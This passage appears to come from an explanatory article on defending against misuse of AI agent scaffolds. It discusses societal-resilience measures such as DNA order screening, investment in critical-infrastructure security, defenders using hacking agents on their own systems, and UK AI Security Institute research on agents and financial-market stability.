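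The remaining approach is *societal resilience*, which means making communities better able to withstand harm and recover from it. These measures do not depend on knowing who built a scaffold or how it works. For instance, someone who uses an agent to design a dangerous virus may still need to order DNA, so companies that make DNA can screen orders. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies with robust screening. Criminals are not bound by this requirement and could look for a company that does not screen, so it helps mainly by giving more companies a reason to screen.

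To counter cyberattacks, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend very large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They expect defenders to need frontier models too. For example, a water company could run a hacking agent against its own pumps and fix the flaws before an attacker found them. Rules that keep such agents from nearly everyone could therefore also weaken defence.

Other threats are less well understood. The UK AI Security Institute's resilience programme studies how people use AI in practice, including whether autonomous agents could make financial markets unstable. Much of this preparation is slow, whereas a new scaffold can spread in a day. A hospital, for example, may take years to replace old equipment that it cannot patch.
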